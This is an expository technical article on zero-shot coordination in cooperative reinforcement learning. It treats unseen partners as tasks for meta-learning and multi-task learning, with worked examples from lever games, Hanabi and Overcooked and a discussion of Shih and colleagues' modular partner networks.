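# Coordinating with Unseen Partners as Meta-Learning or Multi-Task Learning: What the Comparison Explains and Where It Fails

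## What is zero-shot coordination, and what do multi-task learning and meta-learning offer it?

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate with a partner it has never trained or played with. The partner may be a person or a program that another team trained. One approach is to treat each partner as a separate task. Training with many partners is then much like learning many related tasks, for which multi-task learning and meta-learning, two established branches of machine learning, provide methods. This comparison explains much of what works in the field, but it fails in places because partners can behave in ways that tasks don't.

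People regularly face this problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park in a foreign country. Several strangers run over to help. Someone should call an ambulance, someone should check that the cyclist is breathing, and someone should look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they don't all speak the same language. The strangers all want the same thing, so their only difficulty is working out who does what.

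Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) isolate that difficulty with a small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score one point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. Players paired with a stranger have no reason to prefer any lever, so the best they can do is pick at random, for an expected score of 0.1.

This game illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, and "always pull lever seven" is a policy. The players have a *shared reward*, meaning both receive the same score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the most with that partner. If the partner always pulls lever seven, the best response is to pull lever seven too, which earns the full point. Two friends who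 have played often and always meet at lever seven have a *convention*. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's account of a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The friends' choice is arbitrary because lever three would have worked equally well if they had both expected it. The paper also calls the agent under the designer's control the *ego agent*, to distinguish it from its partner.

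### Why agents that train with themselves fail with strangers

The standard way to train an agent for a game is *self-play*, in which copies of the agent play each other. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain why that success doesn't transfer to cooperating with unseen partners. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In a cooperative game, two agents can fail together if they have learned different optimal policies. The lever game, for example, has ten perfect solutions, and each training run arrives at one of them by chance. Every agent scores 1 with its own copy, but agents from two separate runs match only one time in ten. Treutlein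 and colleagues also describe robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Self-play teaches each robot one side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Pairing agents from separate training runs in this way is called *cross-play*, and researchers usually use it as a quick test of whether an agent can work with strangers. Most of the experiments use one of two games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points, and can see their partner's cards but not their own. They share information through a limited supply of hints about colour or rank, and through the meaning they read into each other's moves. The game ends early if they play three cards out of order. Overcooked is a video game, which researchers use in a simplified version. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in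 a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for a shared reward. The standard version hides little information, so the difficulty is in dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

Hu and colleagues measured the size of this failure in Hanabi by training twelve agents with an existing self-play method, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with their own copies, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. They had learned different conventions, each of which works if both partners share it. For example, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

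People did not fare much better with such agents. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi without being experts, and had each of them play one game with a published self-play agent. The average score was 9.15, and 85% of the games ended because the pair had used up its three lives. The average would have been lower if players had not kept the points they made before losing those games. The test was small, but the same agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. So an agent can do well with very similar agents and still be a poor partner for a person, and cross-play results mean little until one knows how different the agents were. In October 2026, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, were still trying to avoid the arbitrary conventions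 that agents pick up from their training partners, by having agents align their visual attention on the same prominent objects.

### Ad hoc teamwork, and two meanings of "zero-shot"

The older name for the general problem is *ad hoc teamwork*. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models as collaborators, traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone and colleagues made it a formal challenge in 2010, asking for a single agent that could join teammates it didn't know on tasks to which every member could contribute. In their scoring method, an evaluator draws a task and a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replaces one random member with the candidate agent, and records the team's score. Of two candidates, the one with the higher total over many repetitions is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. The candidate may know what is in the pool, but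 not which teammates it will get.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists the assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork. The agent could not coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot rewrite their policies, and they all share an objective, although some may also have goals of their own.

Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination as a narrower problem. Several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, build agents separately and cannot agree on strategies beforehand. The problem is to find a learning rule that they should all adopt. Each agent's partner has therefore also been optimised for meeting strangers, rather than being an arbitrary member of a pool. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, uses this fact. Later authors often drop this assumption about the partner, and *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022)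 uses "zero-shot coordination" as a name for ad hoc teamwork methods based on reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error).

Authors also disagree about what "zero-shot" rules out. Some use it to exclude adaptation during play. Hu and colleagues write that the pure form of the problem leaves no time to update a policy after training, and Mirsky and colleagues go further, allowing the learner no behavioural adaptation at all while it interacts. Others exclude only earlier contact with the partner. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, write about cooperating with independently trained partners "without prior interaction". The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) infers its partner's intentions and adapts its strategy to them, which would not be allowed under the first definition.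 Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, likewise have their agent estimate a partner's habits from the interaction so far, in versions of Overcooked and other games where the partner is sometimes out of view.

The two uses are closer than they look. In Hu and colleagues' formal set-up, a policy takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as its input. A network whose weights never change can therefore still behave differently with different partners, because it has seen them do different things. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explicitly allows agents to adapt to each other at test time, as long as they do it within the episode, that is, within one complete play of the game. Treutlein and colleagues expect the best zero-shot policies in many settings to create conventions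 during an episode. Mirsky and colleagues' blanket ban on adaptation looks like the exception. All of these papers exclude practice with the partner beforehand. The comparison with meta-learning requires the looser sense, which excludes only that practice, because an agent that may not adjust to its partner has nothing to gain from learning how to adjust.

### Learning several tasks, and learning to learn

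*Multi-task learning* means training one model on several related tasks together, so that it learns what they share only once. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, illustrates it with a simulated driving problem in which a small neural network had to predict which way to steer from a 32-pixel-wide strip of a road image. Caruana then added eight more predictions from the same strip, such as the position of the road's edges, the number of lanes and the brightness of the surface. All nine predictions used the same sixteen hidden units. The network saw the same images as networks that learned steering alone, but its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best of them and about 28% lower than their average. The prediction of the centre line's brightness, however, did not improve. Related tasks help when they lead the network to learn features that the main task can also use.

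*Meta-learning* prepares a learner for tasks it hasn't seen yet. Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave the idea a simple modern form, in which whole tasks serve as training examples.

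Their easiest demonstration uses sine waves. Each task is to reproduce one wave, with its own height and its own horizontal shift, from a handful of points. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's starting weights and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for its error on wave $i$. For each wave, the method first takes a small correcting step of size $\alpha$, using a few points from that wave:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

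It then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total error *after* the step, $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')$. A short step from the starting weights should give a good fit to any of the waves, even if the starting weights themselves fit none of them well. After this training, five points from a new wave were enough for a good fit. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, the network could predict the curve in the other half, because it had learned that the curves repeat.

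Finn and colleagues compared this with a network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the same few points. The fine-tuned network failed badly. The same input calls for different outputs on different waves, so training on all of them at once produces a poor starting point. Partners create the same problem, because lever three is right with one and lever seven is right with another, though the levers look the same in both cases.

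According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), multi-task learning trains a model to do well on several fixed tasks, whereas meta-learning aims for a model that can learn new tasks quickly. In reinforcement learning, the two approaches also differ in what the agent knows about its task. In *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, the multi-task policy receives a code that identifies the task, while the meta-learned policy gets no code and has to adapt to new tasks from experience.

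Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. A designer could train it across many kitchens instead of just one, so that it learns how to find its way around a new one. Beck and colleagues use "shots" for the practice episodes that an agent gets on a new task before its results count. With zero shots, the agent must earn reward from the first step, while it is still working out what kind of kitchen it is in. This is close to the looser sense of zero-shot coordination, in which the first meeting counts but the agent may adapt during it. Beck and colleagues caution that meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and that the learned way of adapting may work poorly on tasks unlike those it was learned from.

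### Partners as new but related tasks

In the lever game, suppose the agent has ten regular partners, each of whom always pulls a favourite lever. A multi-task agent learns which lever each partner pulls. It scores a point every time with a partner it knows, but what it has learned doesn't help with a stranger. A meta-learning agent learns to watch the first pull and copy it. Over ten rounds with a stranger who also always pulls one lever, it can expect 0.1 points in the first round and a full point in each of the other nine, for a total of 9.1. An agent that pulls at random throughout can expect 1. Copying works only if the partner sticks to the same lever. If two agents each copy the other's last pull and start on different levers, they will swap levers every round and never score.

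In one sentence of their discussion of earlier work, Shih and colleagues write that their approach resembles meta-learning or multi-task learning "if we view collaboration with different partners as new but related tasks". They illustrate the idea with basketball. A player learns to dribble and shoot only once, because those skills are the same with any team. But the hand signal for a bounce pass is specific to a group of teammates, so a newcomer has to learn it.

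They qualify this in the next sentence, adding that they are also interested in how conventions persist across tasks. In their running example, two players face two situations, each with four arms, and score when they both pull the same good arm. In the first situation only one arm is good, so the rules determine the choice. In the second, two arms are good, and the pair settles on one of them after some rounds. If the first situation then changes but the second does not, the pair can be expected to keep its old choice in the second, even though the game as a whole is new.

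Old friends who take up a new sport together have to learn its rules, but they already know a good deal about each other. This advantage would be hard to explain if a partner were just another task, because a new game with an old partner would have no special tie to the games the two had played before. Shih and colleagues let the game and the partner vary separately, using a network with one module for the game and another for each partner.

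## How is a partner turned into a task?

Shih and colleagues described partners as new but related tasks, and this idea has an exact mathematical form. If the partner follows a fixed policy, a two-player game becomes a one-player problem whose rules include that policy. A partner with a different policy changes the rules and so creates a new task.

### Folding the partner into the rules

Two cooks, the ego agent and its partner, stand at opposite ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. If the ego agent steps forward while its partner waits, it gets through, but if both step forward, they collide and neither moves. A pushy partner might step forward 90% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, so the ego agent's step forward would work 10% of the time with the pushy partner and 80% of the time with the polite one. An agent that couldn't see its partner might conclude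 that it had been in two different kitchens, with doors that jam at different rates.

Reinforcement learning describes a one-player problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. To get an MDP from a two-player game, write $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the ego agent's action and $b$ for the partner's action. The rules of the game supply the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ of moving to state $s'$ and the shared reward $R(s,a,b)$. The partner's policy supplies the probability $\pi^p(b \mid s)$ that partner $p$ chooses $b$ in state $s$. For each action the partner might take, work out what the two actions would lead to together, weight that by how likely the partner is to take the action, and add up the results:

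$$T_p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi^p(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

$$R_p(s,a) = \sum_b \pi^p(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b)$$

The partner's action no longer appears on the left-hand sides, which leaves an ordinary MDP. The subscript $p$ shows that the values depend on the partner. In the corridor, $T_p$ is the 0.1 or 0.8 chance of getting through.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that a game becomes an MDP when any number of other agents have fixed policies, and that an optimal policy for this MDP is exactly a best response to those agents. This is because any policy earns the same expected reward in the MDP as in the original game with them. Finding a best response to a known, fixed partner is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any single-agent method can be used.

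The partner can also change which action is best even when the state never changes. *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which each player has five actions and the pair scores by matching. A match on the first action earns 1 point, and matches on the others earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The penalty for a miss is larger for actions with higher match rewards. An ego agent that misses loses 1 point if it chose the first action and nothing if it chose the fifth. With a partner who plays the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the formula for $R_p$ gives the ego agent's first action an expected reward of 0.8, the highest of the five. With a partner who plays all five equally often, the same action has an expected reward of −0.6, and only the fifth action has an expected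 reward above zero, at 0.04.

### Partners who remember

So far the partner has looked only at the current state, but many partners react to what happened earlier. Take a partner in the lever game that always copies the ego agent's last pull. Its policy stays the same even when its actions change from round to round. Adding the ego agent's last pull to the state turns the game back into an MDP. The best response is to choose any lever and stay on it, which earns a point in every round after the first.

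Garrido-Merchán's result covers every partner with a finite memory by making the memory part of the state. If the ego agent can't see that memory, it faces a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which it has to act on incomplete information about the state. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) reduces the search for a best response to a POMDP for any policies the other agents follow, including policies that depend on everything those agents have seen and done. Hanabi needs this version because the partner chooses a hint after seeing the ego agent's cards, which the ego agent can't see, so the ego agent has to work out what its partner was looking at.

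When the partner is a stranger, its policy is also unknown. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats the other agents as "part of the environment" and includes their policies in the hidden part of the state. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that this is valid when the other players draw their strategies at random from a known list and each strategy depends only on a fixed number of recent moves. The state then consists of the situation in the game, the last few moves, and the other players' strategies. The ego agent can see everything except the strategies.

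### The same objective, with partners in place of tasks

A meta-learning agent doesn't know which task it has, so it needs a policy that does well on average while it finds out. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write down this aim for one player and then for two. In the one-player version, chance draws a task $d$ from a task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that give the highest expected total reward:

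$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R_d(s_t, a_t) \Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the agent's history up to step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For the two-player version, they replace the task distribution with a partner distribution $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}} \Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, b_t) \Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\tau_t), \;\; b_t \sim \pi^p(\tau_t^p)$$

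In the first objective, each task has its own reward function $R_d$. In the second, the game has one reward function for everyone, and the partner affects the outcome only through its actions $b_t$. Averaging over those actions, as in the formulas for $T_p$ and $R_p$, turns the second objective into a case of meta-learning in which each task is the problem one partner creates.

Both objectives also give the policy the whole history $\tau_t$, as Hu and colleagues' set-up does, so that it can adapt during play.

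Beck and colleagues make the same substitution for any number of other agents, whom they describe as "(part of) the task". The brackets leave room for the game to vary as well. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* by Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, a task is a pair consisting of one Overcooked kitchen and one teammate. The vocabulary carries over as follows:

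| Meta-learning | Cooperation with strangers |
|---|---|
| Task | Partner's policy, in a given game |
| Task distribution | Partner distribution |
| Optimal policy for one task | Best response to one partner |
| Task inference (working out which task this is) | Partner inference (working out how this partner plays) |
| Exploration | Acting partly to find out how the partner plays |
| New task | Unseen partner |

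Keurulainen and colleagues combine meta-learning with multi-task learning, in which the agent knows its task. They treat the partner's behaviour as the task. During training, their policy network receives a true description of that behaviour, such as the partner's skill level. A separate network with a memory, which they call the task prediction network, learns to predict this description from play. When the agent is deployed, the prediction replaces the true description.

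Partners, like tasks, aren't equally hard. A score of 12 is a worse result when the partner allows at most 20 than a score of 8 when the partner allows at most 10. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, therefore divides the ego agent's score with each test partner by an estimate of what a best response would earn with that partner, and averages the results over all test partners.

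### Holding a belief about the partner

The Bayesian version of the problem treats the partner's policy as a hidden variable, which chance draws before play begins. The ego agent holds a *belief* $\beta_t$, which gives each possible partner a probability. At the start, the belief equals the partner distribution. Each time the partner acts, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the partners who were likely to act that way. For partners who react only to the current state,

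$$\beta_{t+1}(p) = \frac{\beta_t(p)\, \pi^p(b_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_q \beta_t(q)\, \pi^q(b_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the ego agent in the corridor thinks its partner is equally likely to be pushy or polite. If the partner steps forward once, the probability that it is pushy rises from 0.5 to $0.9/(0.9+0.2)$, or about 0.82. If it steps forward at the next meeting too, the probability reaches 0.95.

Garrido-Merchán traces the idea to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 turned uncertainty about other players into uncertainty about a hidden "type" that chance assigns to each of them. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses it for ad hoc coordination. The agent starts with a set of hypothetical types and updates their probabilities as it watches the other players. The hidden variable can also change during play. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for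 LLM Coordination* (2026), the agent keeps a belief about which skill its teammate is carrying out, and updates it in a way that allows for the teammate switching to another skill.

The agent could instead treat everything outside itself as one unknown environment and hold beliefs about $T_p$ and $R_p$ directly. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, argue against this because it mixes several sources of randomness and makes learning harder. An agent that already knows how the kitchen works only has to learn about the cook. If it doesn't know how the kitchen works, it needs beliefs about both, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

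Given a belief about its partner, the agent still has to choose an action, which can be worth taking for what it reveals as well as for the points it scores. Suppose there are five levers, the partner always pulls the same one, and the pair scores 1 point if the ego agent pulls it too. The ego agent finds out only whether the pair scored. A sixth lever scores 0.3 points whatever the partner does. If there is just one round, the ego agent should pull the sixth lever, because guessing the partner's lever scores only 0.2 points on average. If there are two rounds, it should guess first. The guess loses 0.1 points on average in the first round, but one time in five it finds the partner's lever, which then scores 1 point in the second round instead of 0.3. That adds 0.14 points on average, so guessing first scores 0.64 points in expectation, compared with 0.6 for pulling the sixth lever twice.

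The general method is to treat the pair $(s_t, \beta_t)$ as the state and look for a *Bayes-optimal* policy, one with the highest expected total reward. Such a policy needs no added bonus for curiosity, because a better belief is a state from which the agent can expect more reward. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, a Bayes-optimal agent gathers information about others only if doing so raises the reward it can expect before the game ends.

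Zintgraf and colleagues also note that nobody can compute this policy exactly for most games of interest. Meta-learning offers an approximation. According to Garrido-Merchán, when a network with memory trains on many different tasks, its internal state comes to encode something like a belief, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. *VariBAD* (2019) used meta-learning this way for single-agent tasks with varying rewards and transitions, and Zintgraf and colleagues apply the same idea to partners.

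### Fifty rounds with a stubborn partner

Charakorn and colleagues test their agents on a version of the lever game with five levers and fifty rounds, in which each partner repeatedly cycles through the levers in its own order. The arithmetic is easier if the partner instead chooses one lever at random before the first round and pulls it every time.

An agent that knew its partner's lever in advance would earn 50. An agent that picks a lever and never changes it earns 10 on average, although it earns either 50 or nothing in any one episode. An agent that changes levers at random every round also averages 10.

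If the ego agent can see which lever its partner pulls, it should pull the same lever in the next round. It starts out assigning each lever a probability of one-fifth, and after seeing one pull it is certain. It earns an average of 0.2 points in the first round and a full point in each of the other 49, for an average total of 49.2. No policy can do better with a stranger of this kind, because the agent has no way to find out which lever to choose before the first pull.

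If the ego agent sees only its score, it has to try the levers in turn. Each miss rules out one lever and leaves the rest equally likely. The agent is equally likely to find the right lever on any of its first five tries, so it wastes between zero and four rounds. On average, it wastes two rounds and earns 48 points. Seeing the partner's pulls as well as the score therefore adds an average of 1.2 points.

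The example also shows why a designer shouldn't average over partners the way the formulas for $T_p$ and $R_p$ average over one partner's actions. Averaging over the five possible partners would produce a single partner who pulls each lever a fifth of the time in every round. The agent couldn't use that partner's first move to predict its second, and no policy could earn more than 10 with it. A single partner that stands in for all five has to remember which lever it randomly pulled in the first round and then repeat it. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the general case, in which an agent meets a policy drawn at random from several. This is formally a POMDP because the agent can't see which policy was drawn, but an agent that remembers all of its play can use the history as the state and treat the problem as an ordinary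 MDP.

### Four conditions

The usual translation of partners into tasks relies on four conditions.

1. *Test partners resemble training partners.* Beck and colleagues note that work on fast adaptation commonly assumes a single distribution for training and test tasks. The partners themselves can be new, and in *JaxAHT* the test teammates come from a held-out set. But the agent learns habits that suit the mix of partners it trained with. Garrido-Merchán points out that a different mix produces a different policy even if every individual partner stays the same.

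2. *The partner distribution does not depend on how the ego agent is designed.* In the objective for partners, $\theta$ affects only the ego agent's actions, and $\mathcal{P}$ stays the same whatever $\theta$ is. Treutlein and colleagues describe ad hoc teamwork in these terms, as "learning a best response to a distribution over team members". They contrast it with zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense, where the partners' designers are also preparing their agents for strangers.

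3. *The partner's policy is fixed, or the training distribution covers the ways in which it adapts.* Jing and colleagues require that the partner's policy "remains fixed throughout the entire interaction history", so that only the ego agent adapts. The partner who copies the last lever would meet the broader condition, because its rule for reacting never changes. A partner who is still learning can meet it too. Beck and colleagues treat the partner's learning algorithm, together with what it has learned so far, as the task, and restart the partner's learning many times during training. The condition fails if the partner changes in ways that training never covered.

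4. *Neither side remembers anything between episodes.* The partners of Zintgraf and colleagues may adapt within a game, but at the start of each new game "the other agents' memory is reset". Charakorn and colleagues clear the ego agent's memory at the start of every episode too. A second meeting with the same partner is then no different from a first meeting with a stranger who plays the same way.

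## What carries over from one partner to the next?

An agent that has trained with many partners has to separate what holds for all of them from what holds for only one, and multi-task learning offers several ways to do this. The simplest is to share everything by training one policy with all the partners at once.

### One policy for every partner

The four-arm game of Shih and colleagues illustrates the loss this causes. Call its two situations *contexts* A and B, and let a match on a good arm be worth 1 point. Only arm 1 is good in context A, while arms 2 and 4 are good in context B. Suppose that in context B, half of all partners pull arm 2 and half pull arm 4.

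A policy that ignores which partner it has can still earn the full point in context A. In context B, let it pull arm 2 with probability $q$ and arm 4 the rest of the time. Its expected score is

$$\tfrac12\, q + \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac12$$

whatever $q$ is. More training can't raise this, and neither can a larger network. With $k$ equally popular good arms, the score falls to $1/k$. If the partners split 80 to 20, the policy does best by always pulling the popular arm, which earns 0.8 on average but nothing at all with a fifth of its partners. An agent that remembers its partner's earlier pulls can do better, so the limit applies only to policies that choose from the context alone.

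How much a shared policy loses in a larger game depends on how much of that game is like context B. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this loss in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016), using simulated robot soccer in which a few attackers have 50 seconds to score. Their agent joined attackers from one of seven teams, six of which had played in the 2013 RoboCup competition. With one teammate against two defenders, a single policy trained on data from all seven teams scored in 38.2% of attacks. An agent that had a separate policy for each team, and learned by trial and error which scored most often, eventually reached 41.8%. With three teammates against five defenders, the figures were 35.0% and 35.7%. Apparently, much of good attacking play is the same with any of these teammates.

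### A module for the game and a module for each partner

Shih and colleagues want an agent that shares what it learns about context A and keeps separate what it learns about context B. They start from a model of how partners choose. All the tasks in this model have the same states, actions and transitions, and only the reward function $R$ differs. Let $Q^R(s,a,b)$ be the total reward the pair can expect if the ego agent takes action $a$ and the partner takes action $b$ in state $s$, and both play optimally afterwards. If the ego agent responds as well as it can, each partner action has the value

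$$Q^R_s(b) = \max_a Q^R(s,a,b)$$

The four arms have values 1, 0, 0, 0 in context A and 0, 1, 0, 1 in context B. A partner's convention is a function $\rho$ that takes the state and this list of values and returns an action, $b = \rho(s, Q^R_s)$. One such convention is to pull the leftmost of the best arms.

A partner who meets the same state with the same values in a different task will therefore act as before. The model also treats the game and the partner differently, because the rules can determine what every sensible partner does, as in context A, but no sensible partner can pull the same arm in every task. If many training partners all take the same action in some state, that action is probably much better than the rest, and a new partner will probably take it too. Shih and colleagues suggest that the share of partners who take action $b$ might be proportional to $\exp(Q^R_s(b))$. Taken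 literally, this means only 48% of partners would pull the good arm in context A. The hand-designed partners in their experiments, however, pull only good arms.

The network has the same division. A *task module* reads the state and produces two outputs: a probability for each ego action, $g(a \mid s)$, and a list of numbers $z$ that describes the state. Each training partner $i$ has its own *partner module*, which reads only $z$ and produces a second set of probabilities, $h_i(a \mid z)$. To get the policy for partner $i$, the network multiplies the two sets and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

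$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g(a \mid s)\, h_i(a \mid z)$$

Suppose the task module gives arms 2 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each in context B, and the module for a partner who likes arm 2 gives that arm 0.7 and every other arm 0.1. The products are 0.35 for arm 2, 0.05 for arm 4 and zero for the rest. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.875 for arm 2 and 0.125 for arm 4. In context A, the task module puts all its probability on arm 1, so the product does too, whichever arm the partner likes.

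Multiplication alone doesn't produce this split. The task module could give every arm the same probability and leave all the work to the partner modules, and the agent would play equally well with its training partners but have nothing useful to carry over to a new one. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the task module towards the average of the policies for the $n$ training partners:

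$$D(s) = \sum_a \Big|\, g(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s) \,\Big|$$

Training minimises the ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of $D(s)$ over states. Once the policies are best responses, their average puts all its probability on arm 1 in context A and splits it equally between the two good arms in context B.

Averaging usually loses information. Shih and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a condition under which it doesn't: if the ego agent is deterministic, meaning that it answers each partner action in a state with one definite action, the average best response is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners. In other words, the average contains everything there is to know about how best responses vary. The proof is short. Let $f(s,a,b)$ be the probability that the ego agent answers $b$ with $a$. The average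 best response is

$$p(a) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[f(s, a, \rho(s, Q^R_s))\big]$$

For a deterministic agent, $f$ is always 0 or 1, so $p(a)$ is the fraction of partners for whom $a$ is the right answer. That is also the probability that $a$ will be right for a new partner from the same distribution. If the agent could answer with a coin flip, an even split between arms 2 and 4 could mean either that half the partners call for arm 2 and half for arm 4, or that every partner calls for a coin flip between them.

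Determinism is a mild requirement because there is always at least one deterministic best response to a fixed, known partner. The lemma's more important limitation is that it covers only one state at a time, so it doesn't describe how a partner's choices in different states are related.

### Tests in three games

Shih and colleagues compared their network with three alternatives: a single policy shared by all partners, a network with the same kind of separate partner modules but no pull towards the average, and first-order MAML, which needs less computation than the full method that Finn and colleagues demonstrated on sine waves. Shih and colleagues trained each agent with a set of partners, then continued training it with one new partner and measured how quickly its score rose.

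The first game was a larger version of the arms game, with four contexts and eight arms. The number of contexts with two good arms ranged from one in the easiest version to all four in the hardest. Some partners came from self-play, and others were hand-designed to choose one of the good arms in each context and stick to it. The agent trained with either ten self-play partners or four hand-designed ones, and was tested with the same number.

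In the second game, two players try to reproduce a pattern on a two-by-two grid. The ego agent can see the pattern but moves only the red block. Its partner moves the blue block and sees only the working grid. Each correctly placed block earns 10 points, and the players have six turns between them. The ego agent therefore has to use its first move to show the partner where the blue block goes. Each hand-designed partner interprets that move using its own fixed code, in which red at top left might mean blue at top right. This code is a convention, separate from the rules that govern placing the red block.

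The third game was a small version of Hanabi, with one colour, five ranks, two cards in each hand and a maximum score of 5. The agent trained with four self-play partners and was tested with four others.

The network with the penalty generally learned to play with new partners fastest in all three games. Shih and colleagues show this with learning curves rather than a table of scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the advantage. In the first two games, they also measured how close the task module came to the true average best response. It came closest with $\lambda = 0.5$, the strongest penalty they tried. Even without the penalty, the module came closer than the baselines they could measure, which suggests that the two-part design produces some of the separation by itself.

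The experiments use a few simple partners and a reduced version of Hanabi. They show that the split helps when a game divides cleanly into forced moves and free choices, but they can't show how well it would work in full Hanabi, where it is hard even to determine which actions are optimal. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they leave Hanabi out of the comparison with true averages.

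### What the split depends on

The agent must know who its partner is to choose the right partner module. That is reasonable for a robot that works with the same few colleagues every day, but the agent has no module for a stranger.

Shih and colleagues adapt to a new partner by keeping the task module, attaching a partner module with fresh weights, and training both with that partner. Before this training, the fresh module gives all actions roughly equal probability, so the agent approximately follows the task module alone. It chooses arm 1 in context A and either arm 2 or arm 4, with equal probability, in context B. At the first meeting it therefore scores about 1 and 0.5, the same as the shared policy. The gain comes during training, because the agent has to choose between two arms instead of searching all four. This is fast learning with a new partner, but it isn't zero-shot coordination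 in either sense used in the field.

The paper's zero-shot result concerns familiar partners on a new task. The agent first learns a game with $2n$ partners. When the game changes, it freezes the modules of the first $n$ partners and retrains the task module by playing the new game with them. It then plays the new game with the other $n$ partners, using their old modules and no further training. In the arms game, Shih and colleagues moved the good arm in contexts that had only one and left the other contexts unchanged. In the block game, they reversed the meaning of the red and white cells. Their network scored higher in both games than the modular baseline without the penalty. The test couldn't include the shared policy, which has no partner modules to recombine. The hand-designed partners were programmed to keep their conventions, so the test shows that the agent can carry a convention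 to a new task if its partner does too. Shih and colleagues ran a separate study to see whether human pairs keep their conventions when the task changes.

The penalty can also cause the task module to learn a convention as if it were a rule. If every training partner happened to pull arm 2 in context B, the average best response would put all its weight on arm 2, and the task module would give arm 4 as little weight as a bad arm. If partners choose at random between two good arms, all $n$ agree in a given context with probability $2^{1-n}$, or one in eight for four partners. Shih and colleagues avoided this by spreading their hand-designed partners evenly over the good arms.

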